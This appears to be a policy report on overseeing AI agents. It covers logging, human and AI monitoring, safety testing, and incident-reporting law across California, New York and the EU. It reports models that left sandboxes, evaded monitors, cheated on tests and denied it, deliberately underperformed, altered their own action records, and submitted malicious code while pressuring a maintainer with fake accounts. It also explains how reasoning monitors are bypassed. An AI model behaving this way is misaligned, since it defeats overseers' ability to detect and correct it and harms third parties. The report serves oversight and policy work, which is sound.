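|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Sent out for comment on 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Now a separate part |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | German comment period ran from 7 August to 7 October 2026 |
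| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | Sent out for comment in November 2025, with publication listed for June 2027 |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance on human oversight | Twelve-week ballot began on 24 November 2025 |

### One decision, step by step

The Austrian grid company in the earlier example uses an agent to schedule maintenance, and should take a line to Slovenia out of service only when demand there is below 400 megawatts. At 10:00, the agent proposes taking such a line out of service from 14:00 to 18:00 because sensor readings indicate that a joint may be overheating.

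1. *The log entry.* Software outside the agent records the proposal, the time, the model's version, the sensor reading and the demand forecast, which is 380 megawatts. The agent has no means of editing the entry.
2. *The automated check.* A program with no AI in it fetches the forecast for itself and confirms that 380 is below 400. It also finds that these forecasts are often wrong by 30 megawatts, which is more than the margin of 20.
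3. *The alert.* At 10:05 the program sends an engineer in each country the proposal, the reason for concern and a deadline for answering.
4. *The human decision.* The Slovenian engineer knows that a steelworks will restart that afternoon and add 50 megawatts, taking demand to 430. She refuses, and the two engineers agree on 22:00 instead, when demand should be about 300.
5. *The record.* The software stores who decided what, when and why, along with the information each engineer saw. It later adds the actual demand, so that a reviewer can judge whether the refusal was right.

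The time available for the decision is the time until the harm could begin, minus the time it takes to raise the alert and the time an intervention needs to take effect. Here the line would go out after four hours, the alert took five minutes, and recalling the repair crew would take 45 minutes, so the engineers have three hours and ten minutes to decide. If the agent controlled the switches itself, a mistake could overload the remaining lines within seconds. No person could decide that quickly, so the company would need an automatic barrier.

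A standard should also specify what happens if nobody answers an alert. If the power line stays in service by default, a missed alert only delays the repair, whereas treating silence as approval to disconnect the line could cause a blackout. The joint could fail during the wait, so the alert should include how urgent the repair is.

Manheim and Homewood think a supervisor generally needs to understand a system's inputs and outputs, its components and how they interact, and how it responds to different kinds of change. The engineers therefore need to know where the forecast comes from, how often it is wrong, and that the agent has no information about the steelworks. They don't need to understand the model's weights. They also need the authority to refuse without waiting for a manager.

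### Where supervisors fail

Human supervision is sometimes only a formality. Manheim and Homewood describe automated systems whose design leaves no room for the supervisor's judgement. But supervisors with real authority also make mistakes, and the best evidence of this comes from medicine and aviation.

In a 2023 experiment published in *Radiology*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%.

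Experience helped, but not nearly enough. The percentages may not apply to supervising an agent, which is a different task from classifying an image. But supervisors may be even less alert to an agent's mistakes if it makes them less often than this system did.

People who rely on alarms often miss events that the alarms fail to flag. In a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some students a computer aid that usually alerted them when something needed their attention. These students missed about 41% of the events the aid failed to flag, even though their instruments showed those events. Students without the aid missed about 3%. Any oversight that relies on an alert to prompt human review could have the same weakness.

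Too many alerts are also a problem. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of computerised drug-safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably right, because the alerts were often irrelevant, but people who see many irrelevant alerts get used to dismissing them. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied the records of 112 primary-care clinicians and found that the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during the same patient visit.

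False alarms are hard to avoid when real dangers are rare. Suppose a monitor reviews 10 million agent runs, of which 100 are dangerous. It catches 99 of those but also flags one in every 1,000 harmless runs. Staff receive about 10,100 alerts, of which only about 1% are real. Even if the monitor flagged only one in every 10,000 harmless runs, staff would still receive about ten false alerts for every real one.

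Agents can also act too fast for anyone to review each step. Hugging Face recovered 7,677 actions from 11 July, or about one every 11 seconds. If each took two minutes to check, reviewing them all would take 32 people an eight-hour shift. People can therefore approve only the few actions that matter most, and some other mechanism has to monitor the rest.

Human supervision is still useful, as the Slovenian engineer knew something that no program did. But a company should measure how well its supervisors perform, for example by planting wrong proposals among the real ones and blocking any that the supervisors approve. If they approve 6 of 20, the company should assume that they miss about 30% of similar mistakes. With so few trials, the true figure could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%, so the company would need to plant more.

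### Monitoring by other AI systems

AI developers increasingly use other AI systems to monitor their agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers that come before any human response. Probes first look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. A model then reviews the agent's behaviour, another agent investigates, and a further automated investigation follows.

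According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI said on 18 November 2026 that it now monitors most internal and external uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools. In October, it said that it monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported that outside testers found gaps in the monitoring OpenAI had in July.

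A standard could set requirements for such monitoring whatever the model's abilities, and the two most important are probably *coverage* and *independence*.

Coverage is the share of an AI system's activity that the monitor sees, and a single percentage can be misleading. Before the July breach, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding agents' traffic was outside its monitoring, mostly in custom or local setups (reported by SecurityBrief New Zealand). But 0.1% of 10 million runs would still be 10,000 runs, and unusual setups may be riskier than average. The figure also covered only coding agents. The breach came from test runs, which nobody monitored by default, according to the OpenAI employee who spoke to Booth.

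Companies should report monitoring coverage separately for training, testing, internal use and customers' use, and say what they count. A claim to monitor "most" external uses could mean 51% or 99% of them.

Independence means that a failure in the agent should not also disable or mislead the monitor. The agent should have no access to the monitor's settings or the original logs. Staff who receive alerts should be able to stop a project without permission from the team running it. Independence between models is harder to achieve. OpenAI used its own GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor its coding agents, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026). Models from one developer may well share blind spots. A competitor's model might have different ones, but the developer would have to show its confidential work to a rival.

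Many monitors also read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. This is useful only while the reasoning reflects what the model is going to do. If developers penalise a model in training whenever its reasoning looks suspicious, it may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and still behave just as badly. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports, citing OpenAI's safety documentation, that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. A standard should therefore require monitors to check actions as well as reasoning.

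The number of alerts is weak evidence of how well a monitor works. LLMBase reported about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity that needed human review in March 2026, and none at the highest level, while AINews put the number of agent runs at tens of millions. So few alerts could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed incidents. Planting incidents would help here too, because the company would know how many the monitor should find. OpenAI does something similar by testing its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

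### When the supervisor is in another country

Suppose a developer in California runs and monitors the model behind the Austrian grid agent. Austrian engineers approve the agent's schedules, and a mistake could leave Slovenian homes without power. Each party has only part of the record. The developer has the model's reasoning, the grid company has the proposals and decisions, and the Slovenian authority knows what happened to the power supply.

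Article 14 gives the supervising role to people chosen by the deployer and does not require any of them to be in the country that could suffer the damage. A contract between the two grid operators could give a Slovenian engineer a vote, as in the example above. It could also require the Californian monitor to alert both control rooms directly, at any hour and in a language the staff understand.

Data-protection law limits how these parties can share logs, which may include employees' names, private messages or customers' details. EU law allows companies to send personal data outside the EU only under certain conditions, such as an official finding that the receiving country protects it adequately, or approved contract clauses. Even within the EU, the grid company needs a lawful reason to share the data and should share no more than necessary. Replacing names with codes reduces the risk, but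 the data usually remains personal data for a company that can reverse the codes.

One solution is to keep two logs. The short log would list the time, the agent, the action, the result of the automated check and the human decision, and would leave out names. The Slovenian authority could receive it routinely. The full log would stay with the company, which would have to release the relevant part within a fixed time after an incident. The short log might still reveal weak points in the grid, so the authority would have to protect it.

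This works for countries that know in advance that an agent could affect them. The Brazilian hospital in the earlier example has no contract with the agent's operator and may not know that the agent exists. It could still send the operator the times and network addresses of the suspicious commands, without any patient data, and ask whether they match the operator's logs. A standard could require an answer within a day. The hospital would first have to identify the operator, which may require help from the cloud company or a government.

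Privacy can also conflict with oversight inside a single company. In the coding-agent system that SecurityBrief New Zealand describes, people saw only the interactions the monitor had flagged. This protects employees from unnecessary scrutiny, but no one sees the problems the monitor misses. Reviewing a small random sample of interactions would help find these problems, but it would somewhat reduce privacy.

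Finally, the logs must still exist when someone asks for them. Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, companies will have to keep those systems' logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. OpenAI told Australia about the breach of its statistics portal 84 days after it happened. If a company that took this long to notify a country deleted its logs after 30 days, the evidence would be gone before the country knew to ask for it.

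## Testing for loss of control

A company can test whether its human supervisors catch bad proposals by planting some, because it knows which ones are bad. Testing the AI agent itself is harder because nobody can list everything it might do, and it may behave differently when it detects signs of a test.

### Ability, tendency and safeguards

Tests for loss of control measure three different things, which the Austrian grid company's scheduling agent can illustrate.

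A *capability test* measures the most a system can do. Testers put the agent in a copy of the company's network, tell it to disconnect a power line, and give it any tools and time that might help.

A *propensity test* measures what a system tends to do when nobody asks it to misbehave. For example, testers give the agent ordinary scheduling work during a simulated storm, leave a password for the switches within its reach, and see whether it uses the password.

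A *safeguard test* checks whether the protections around the system work. Testers try to disconnect a line without an engineer's approval, either by taking the agent's place themselves or by telling a strong model to attack. They also measure how long the staff take to notice and stop the attempt.

| Test | What a bad result proves | What a good result proves | Does it depend on capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
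| Capability | The system can do it | These testers could not get the system to do it with these tools | Entirely |
| Propensity | The system sometimes does it | The system did not do it in these situations | Partly, because a system can't do what is beyond its ability, and more capable systems may be better at recognising tests |
| Safeguards | The protection can fail | The protection withstood these attacks | Partly, because a barrier needs attackers as strong as the system it has to hold, but a drill in stopping the system hardly depends on capability |

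In every row, a bad result proves more than a good one. For example, a single escape shows that an agent can escape, but an agent might still escape later however many attempts it has failed.

In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that models could deliberately underperform when told to, but that it had not yet seen them try to do so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Even if models never do this unprompted, the ability makes capability tests less reliable, because a low score might be deliberate.

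Cheating causes the opposite problem, because a model that cheats may score well without having the ability being tested. Its cheating is still good evidence of what it tends to do. UK AISI tested five leading models on cyber tasks, and all five cheated, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Most would not admit it when asked. In one test that the institute had accidentally made impossible, a model used an outside service to try to get into the institute's test infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The institute treats the cheating rates it measured as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases.

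A developer needs all three kinds of evidence to argue that a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines them. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from their known misalignment is low, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some of this were wrong. It also concedes that the models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken several of these claims at once.

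### Results from 2026

Anthropic tested how its models tend to behave in a sandbox that it had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

The fall from 39% to about 3% is too large to be chance in a test of any reasonable size. The gap between 3.1% and 3.3% could be chance, because Anthropic would have needed about 60,000 scenarios per model for so small a difference to be statistically significant. A rate of 3.1% is still about one scenario in 32. The rate in real tasks would probably be lower, because a normal sandbox should be stronger and most tasks give an agent less reason to leave.

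An AISI test in July produced a much worse result. The institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It deliberately gave the model internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic uses in its general releases were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The institute says this caused no real-world harm (UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026)).

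Nine of 43 runs is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could be from about 10% to 36%. That range applies only to this challenge with these tools.

AISI's most recent results, from December, are mainly about safeguards. Researchers told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The rate for an unnamed newer model was 32%. The monitor caught almost every case that required the most complex actions.

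The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. If it made an attempt in all the others, about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The 16% figure is more relevant to a company that expects its model to refuse in real use as well, while the 45% figure is better for judging the monitor, which has to work when the model doesn't refuse.

Mythos 5.2's rates of 3.1% in one test and 45% in another are therefore consistent. Anthropic measured how often the model went outside its limits unasked, while AISI measured how often it did so without being caught when told to try. A headline that quoted only one figure would be misleading.

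The same research found that newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems this way that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models could only solve problems that would take about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have nothing to read in such cases. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these results, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

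Developers can also search records of past runs. After the July breach at Hugging Face, Anthropic looked for similar incidents involving its own models and found three in roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests where it thought the model could have reached the internet. It later found a fourth in transcripts that this search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

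Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of one in 120 million, and three in 141,000 is one in 47,000. The second rate is far more informative, because most of the 481 million runs probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. A standard should require developers to report how often a system failed when it had the opportunity, as well as how often it failed overall.

These incidents made Anthropic less certain about the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, so in September it raised its rating of that risk from very low to low (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026).

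### How much 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the grid company puts its agent through 300 independent trials and the agent never breaks a rule. This does not prove that the agent is safe, because an agent with a 1% chance of breaking a rule in each trial would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in 300 trials is (1 − *p*)^300. For a rate of 1%, this is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If the company sees no failures, it can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. The "rule of three" approximates this upper limit as three divided by the number of trials, provided none of them failed.

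Now suppose each trial tested one action and the agent will take a million actions in use. A failure rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, but the company can't tell from the test whether to expect 10,000 failures or none.

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, the company would need about three million trials without a failure. Even that might not be enough, because an agent with a failure rate of one in a million has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a million actions. To reduce that chance to 5%, the rate would have to be about one in 20 million, and the company would need about 58 million trials without a failure to show it.

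These figures depend on what counts as a trial. If each trial covered a task of 500 actions, a million actions would amount to 2,000 tasks, and a 1% failure rate would mean 20 failures. Many actions, such as reading a weather forecast, are also harmless, so the company should concentrate its trials on actions that could cause a blackout.

The trials must also be independent, and repeated runs of the same scenario often aren't, so the company would learn more from simulating ten different storms than from simulating the same storm ten times. If it ran 10 scenarios 30 times each and the agent always did the same thing in a given scenario, the 300 trials would provide only as much evidence as 10. The true failure rate could then be as high as 26%.

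Testing the safeguards separately can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose 300 clean trials show that the agent tries to reach the switches less than 1% of the time, and 300 failed attacks show that the barrier lets through less than 1% of attempts. If the two are independent, the agent should get through less than once in 10,000 trials. Showing this directly would take about 30,000 clean trials, compared with 600 for the two tests together. The combined claim is slightly less certain because either half could be wrong. It also assumes that the agent's real attempts would resemble the testers' attacks, which would be false if the agent tried only after finding a weakness.

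A failure rate of one in 10,000 would still mean up to 100 failures in a million actions, so testing cannot replace keeping the agent away from the switches.

### What test recognition does to a pass

These calculations all assume that the agent behaves in tests as it does in use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs in the institute's pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts, according to 凤凰网科技.

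A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic's audits used a stricter measure, which counted a transcript only if the model's internal activity suggested that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 met that standard in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic wants its models to behave the same whether or not they think they are being tested. If they did, recognising a test would do no harm. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because without such an estimate nobody can say how far to discount a good result.

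A made-up example shows how much this could weaken the evidence from a test. Suppose a model classifies 96% of trials as tests and never breaks its limits in those, but breaks them in 5% of the runs it classifies as real work. Only 12 of 300 trials would then be informative, and the chance of seeing no failures in those 12 is 0.95^12, or 54%. Testers who saw no failures in all 300 trials would conclude that the failure rate was below 1%, when in real use it could be 5%.

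More trials would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. In 7,500 trials, the testers could expect 15 failures, an apparent failure rate of 0.2%.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. AISI researchers recreated the July incident in simulations and found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in other companies' models. It recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seemed to think the situation was simulated. This seems right, because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones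 is dangerous whatever its motives.

When a model suspects a test, a pass is therefore much weaker evidence of safe behavior, though a failure keeps most of its value as evidence of a problem. This makes improvements in test results harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers examined the July incident, but Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether better training or awareness of the test explains this (XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)). Either could also explain the improvement from 39% to 3.1% in Anthropic's sandbox test.

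One response is to make tests more realistic, for instance by using copies of real work, but this can also make them more dangerous. AISI had given its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and that access let them act against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests live and reconsidered their design before resuming most of its work around the start of October (UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)). Testers can keep some of the realism by simulating the internet, but a poor simulation gives the model another clue that it is being tested.

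Testers could also deliberately vary the clues that an agent is being tested. If the agent behaves equally well in an obvious test and in one it almost never recognises, its good behaviour in the obvious test is more credible. Drills that measure how fast staff can cut off an agent are less affected by whether it recognises the test, because they don't rely on the agent behaving naturally.

### What the EU Code asks of evaluations

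Companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must use state-of-the-art evaluations of a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", and do some open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour.

The Code's appendix on evaluations sets out what makes an evaluation rigorous. Testers should work hard enough to draw out the model's full abilities and minimise the risk that it deceives them, for example by underperforming on purpose. Results should be reproducible and hold outside the test. The appendix mentions large enough samples and statistical power but doesn't set a number of trials.

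Companies must also test whether their safety measures work as planned, and whether someone could get around them or switch them off. Evaluation teams need enough time, and the Code suggests at least 20 working days for most risks. Independent outside evaluators must test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

This covers all three kinds of test, which makes it a better basis for a standard than a list of dangerous abilities. But the "and/or" would let a company put most of its effort into capability tests, which are the easiest to score, and very little into testing how its agents behave during long unsupervised work. The Code also concentrates on models put on the European market, so it is less suited to a research prototype like the one that carried out most of the July breach. A test standard based on the Code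 could close part of this gap by requiring safeguard tests before any agent practises cyberattacks, even inside the company.

### What the Singapore Consensus finds missing

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, edited by Casper and Mindermann (2026), describes the assessment of loss of control as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the document, including staff of leading American and Chinese developers and of several governments' AI institutes.

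Most of the existing evidence comes from tests of individual abilities, such as whether models can copy themselves, resist shutdown or improve their own scaffolding. These tests are more concrete than imagined scenarios, but researchers cannot tell from the results whether the abilities together would lead to a loss of control. The document therefore calls for better measures of how often and why systems use abilities that undermine control, and for red lines clear enough to apply in practice.

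The worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, and established methods cannot give a high-confidence estimate of the worst case. Testers can get closer to it by removing a model's refusals, giving it tools or slightly modifying its internal workings, but they still can't rule out worse behaviour.

Loss of control can have causes other than a single misbehaving model. People might deliberately release highly autonomous agents, many systems might interact badly, or institutions might gradually hand over their decisions to AI. Testing one model before release would miss all of these. It would also miss failures in the developer's own organisation. For example, no test of the model would have predicted OpenAI's decision in June 2026 to let a suspicious run continue. Casper and Mindermann note that audits of how AI companies handle risk are still uncommon.

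The remaining problem is giving outside evaluators access to models. Researchers know how to build secure arrangements in which an evaluator cannot copy the model and the developer cannot see which tests the evaluator runs. Hiding the tests matters for test recognition, because a developer that knows the questions could train its model to answer them. According to the document, companies have adopted such arrangements more slowly than the technology allows. This is arguably encouraging, since a regulator could require access now without waiting for a scientific breakthrough.

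### Joint tests by government institutes

Government AI institutes have begun to test agents together. In 2025 their international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, held its third joint exercise. Participants came from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Commission. Singapore led multilingual tests of whether agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud, and the UK led tests of their cyber abilities. The teams took tasks from public benchmarks and used both open-weight and closed-weight models. The network's report, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), focuses more on testing methods than on the models' scores.

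A companion exercise, which tested models rather than agents, gives a better idea of the language problem. Teams translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The strength of the models' safeguards varied by language and type of harm. Human reviewers sometimes disagreed with the AI models that graded the answers. The network concluded that testers need translations that fit the local culture, better-tested instructions for AI graders and clearer guidelines for human reviewers.

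Testing teams can also disagree about how to score agents. Suppose an agent receives a request in Kiswahili to send out a customer's private data, misunderstands it and sends nothing. One team might record a safe result because no data leaked, while another might record a failure to understand, which doesn't show whether the agent would have refused had it understood. The teams can settle this only by reading the agent's steps as well as its final result.

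Test settings can matter just as much. If an agent solves a cyber task in 20% of attempts, a team that allows one attempt will report a 20% success rate, while a team that allows five independent attempts and counts any success will report 67%. Both figures would be right, but a government comparing them might think they came from different agents.

A common method should therefore specify, or at least require teams to report, the model's version, its tools, the time and number of attempts allowed, which safeguards are on, how many scenarios are substantially different, and how graders treat refusals. Without this information, one country could hardly rely on another's results. The institutes would also need a shared stock of unpublished tasks, because developers can train models on public ones, sometimes by accident.

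Tests for leaks, fraud and cyber skills are only partly about loss of control. A more direct test would be whether an agent stops when told to, in whatever language the person speaks. For the grid agent, the institutes could check whether an instruction in Slovenian works as reliably as one in German. They should also test the shutdown mechanism that sits outside the model, which ought to work in any language.

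## Reporting incidents and responding across borders

A government can't respond to an incident it doesn't know about, and often only the developer knows whose AI agent caused it. California and the EU already have rules on when developers must report incidents, and New York's take effect in January 2027. These rules mainly ensure that a domestic regulator finds out, and none clearly requires anyone to tell a foreign government.

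### Three reporting duties

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), developers of frontier models must report any "critical safety incident". The term covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.
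- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Tests designed to elicit such deception don't count.

The RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, uses the same four triggers but a much shorter deadline. In the EU's Code of Practice, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets different deadlines for different kinds of harm.

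| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| The clock starts when the developer | Discovers the incident | Determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | Becomes aware that its model was involved |
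| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |

Neither American law requires the victims to be American. If a runaway agent killed one patient in Brazil, its Californian developer would have to tell the Office of Emergency Services. California could then pass the report to its legislature, its governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the law does not list foreign governments. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", which arguably includes foreign ones. The 24-hour rule might also require a report to a foreign authority, because a Brazilian agency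 could be the most suitable one if the people in danger were in Brazil, but neither law makes this clear.

### Did OpenAI have to report the July breach?

California law probably would not require the Hugging Face breach to be reported. The breach injured nobody, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the trigger for deception could apply. METR found that many agents had researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and the test they were taking was designed to measure hacking, not deception. But they were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer, and it is doubtful that this showed a materially greater risk of a catastrophe.

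Booth is therefore probably right that the law did not compel OpenAI to disclose the breach. But he oversimplifies the two state laws when he says they apply only to incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. They would also apply to a loss of control that injured one person.

If SB 53 did apply, OpenAI had until 3 August to report the incident, 15 days after it connected its agents to the breach. A report would not have informed the public, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law.

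New York's law could not apply because it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Even if it had been in force, it would have been doubtful whether its triggers were met, as with California's law.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act made the breach reportable. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it probably falls outside the Act's reporting duty, because the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market and the model was unreleased. Herbosch (2026) considers the breach reportable in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, but warns that future incidents may not be. Two facts favour a duty to report. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, was already on sale, and OpenAI has signed the Code, which covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". But the unreleased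 prototype carried out most of the intrusion, and a voluntary code cannot widen the Act's scope. If the duty did apply, the Code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches passed on 24 July.

Küsters compares this gap with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights too. This is a good comparison because AI developers deliberately test the most dangerous abilities before release.

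OpenAI's other incidents show how unclear the EU's reporting duty is. The company filed a report about the German wiki that its agents had used as a message board, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission would not say when it received the report. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable harm there, so it is unclear which of the Code's deadlines applied, if any. OpenAI filed no formal report in the RubyGems case, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, and the Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be to require one.

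The AI Office has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their incidents over the summer, because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews story). Since August the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In California, a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of at most $1 million.

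### How high the bar should be

Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank on AI and the law, told Booth that under the two state laws "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported". Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, says the version his colleagues first passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the July breach. He blames lobbying by OpenAI and others for a final text that "allows companies to hide events like this".

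Bores's claim about the earlier text is plausible. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the earlier version covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model autonomously doing something no user had requested. The July breach fits that description well, though OpenAI could still have disputed whether it pointed to critical harm.

There are also reasonable arguments for a high bar. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* suggests that the final wording may make it easier for developers to comply in several states. California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A low bar could also overwhelm the regulator with reports. OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity in March 2026. If the company had to report each one and an official spent two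 hours on it, reviewing that company's reports alone would take about 12 full-time officials.

These are reasons to limit the number of reports, but not to wait until someone is hurt. A better trigger would be an agent entering another organisation's computers without permission. Staff can recognise this without estimating the risk of a catastrophe. It also seems to be rare, as Anthropic found only four serious cases when it searched its records. This trigger would have covered the July breach and the Australian portal. It should apply to tests as well as products on the market.

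Developers could keep records of less serious events and send regulators regular summaries. They might use SB 53's existing confidential channel, through which large developers must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Under the EU Code, developers should provide data on *near misses*, where a serious incident could have happened but didn't, only if they appear connected to an incident that did happen.

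### What a foreign government would need to know

California's reporting form has four parts: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. An official in Brazil who received only this form would not know whether any Brazilian computer was affected.

The Code asks for much more, including the victims, the chain of events, the model involved, what the developer has done and what it recommends that the authorities do. A later report adds the root cause. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* notes that the Commission has had a standard form for this since November 2025. For a foreign government, the most useful additions would be:

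- the countries whose systems the agent reached, and when
- network addresses, account names and similar clues that let a victim recognise the agent in its own logs
- any stolen credentials that may still work
- whether the agent has stopped, and how the developer checked
- someone who can answer questions at any hour.

With this information, the Brazilian official could ask hospitals to search their logs for the addresses, block them and replace the stolen passwords that night. Details of how the agent broke in could help other attackers, so they should go to the maker of the flawed software and would not have to be in the report.

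A developer will rarely know all of this at once, so it should send what it has within hours and mark what is still uncertain. The Code already allows incomplete first reports, but it requires updates only every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, whereas the whole attack on Hugging Face took less than five days.

### The nuclear precedent

After the reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union told other countries nothing for more than two days. The first clear warning abroad came on 28 April, when a worker set off a radiation alarm at a nuclear plant in Sweden. Governments can evidently negotiate over safety quickly after a disaster, since they adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the explosion, and it came into force a month later.

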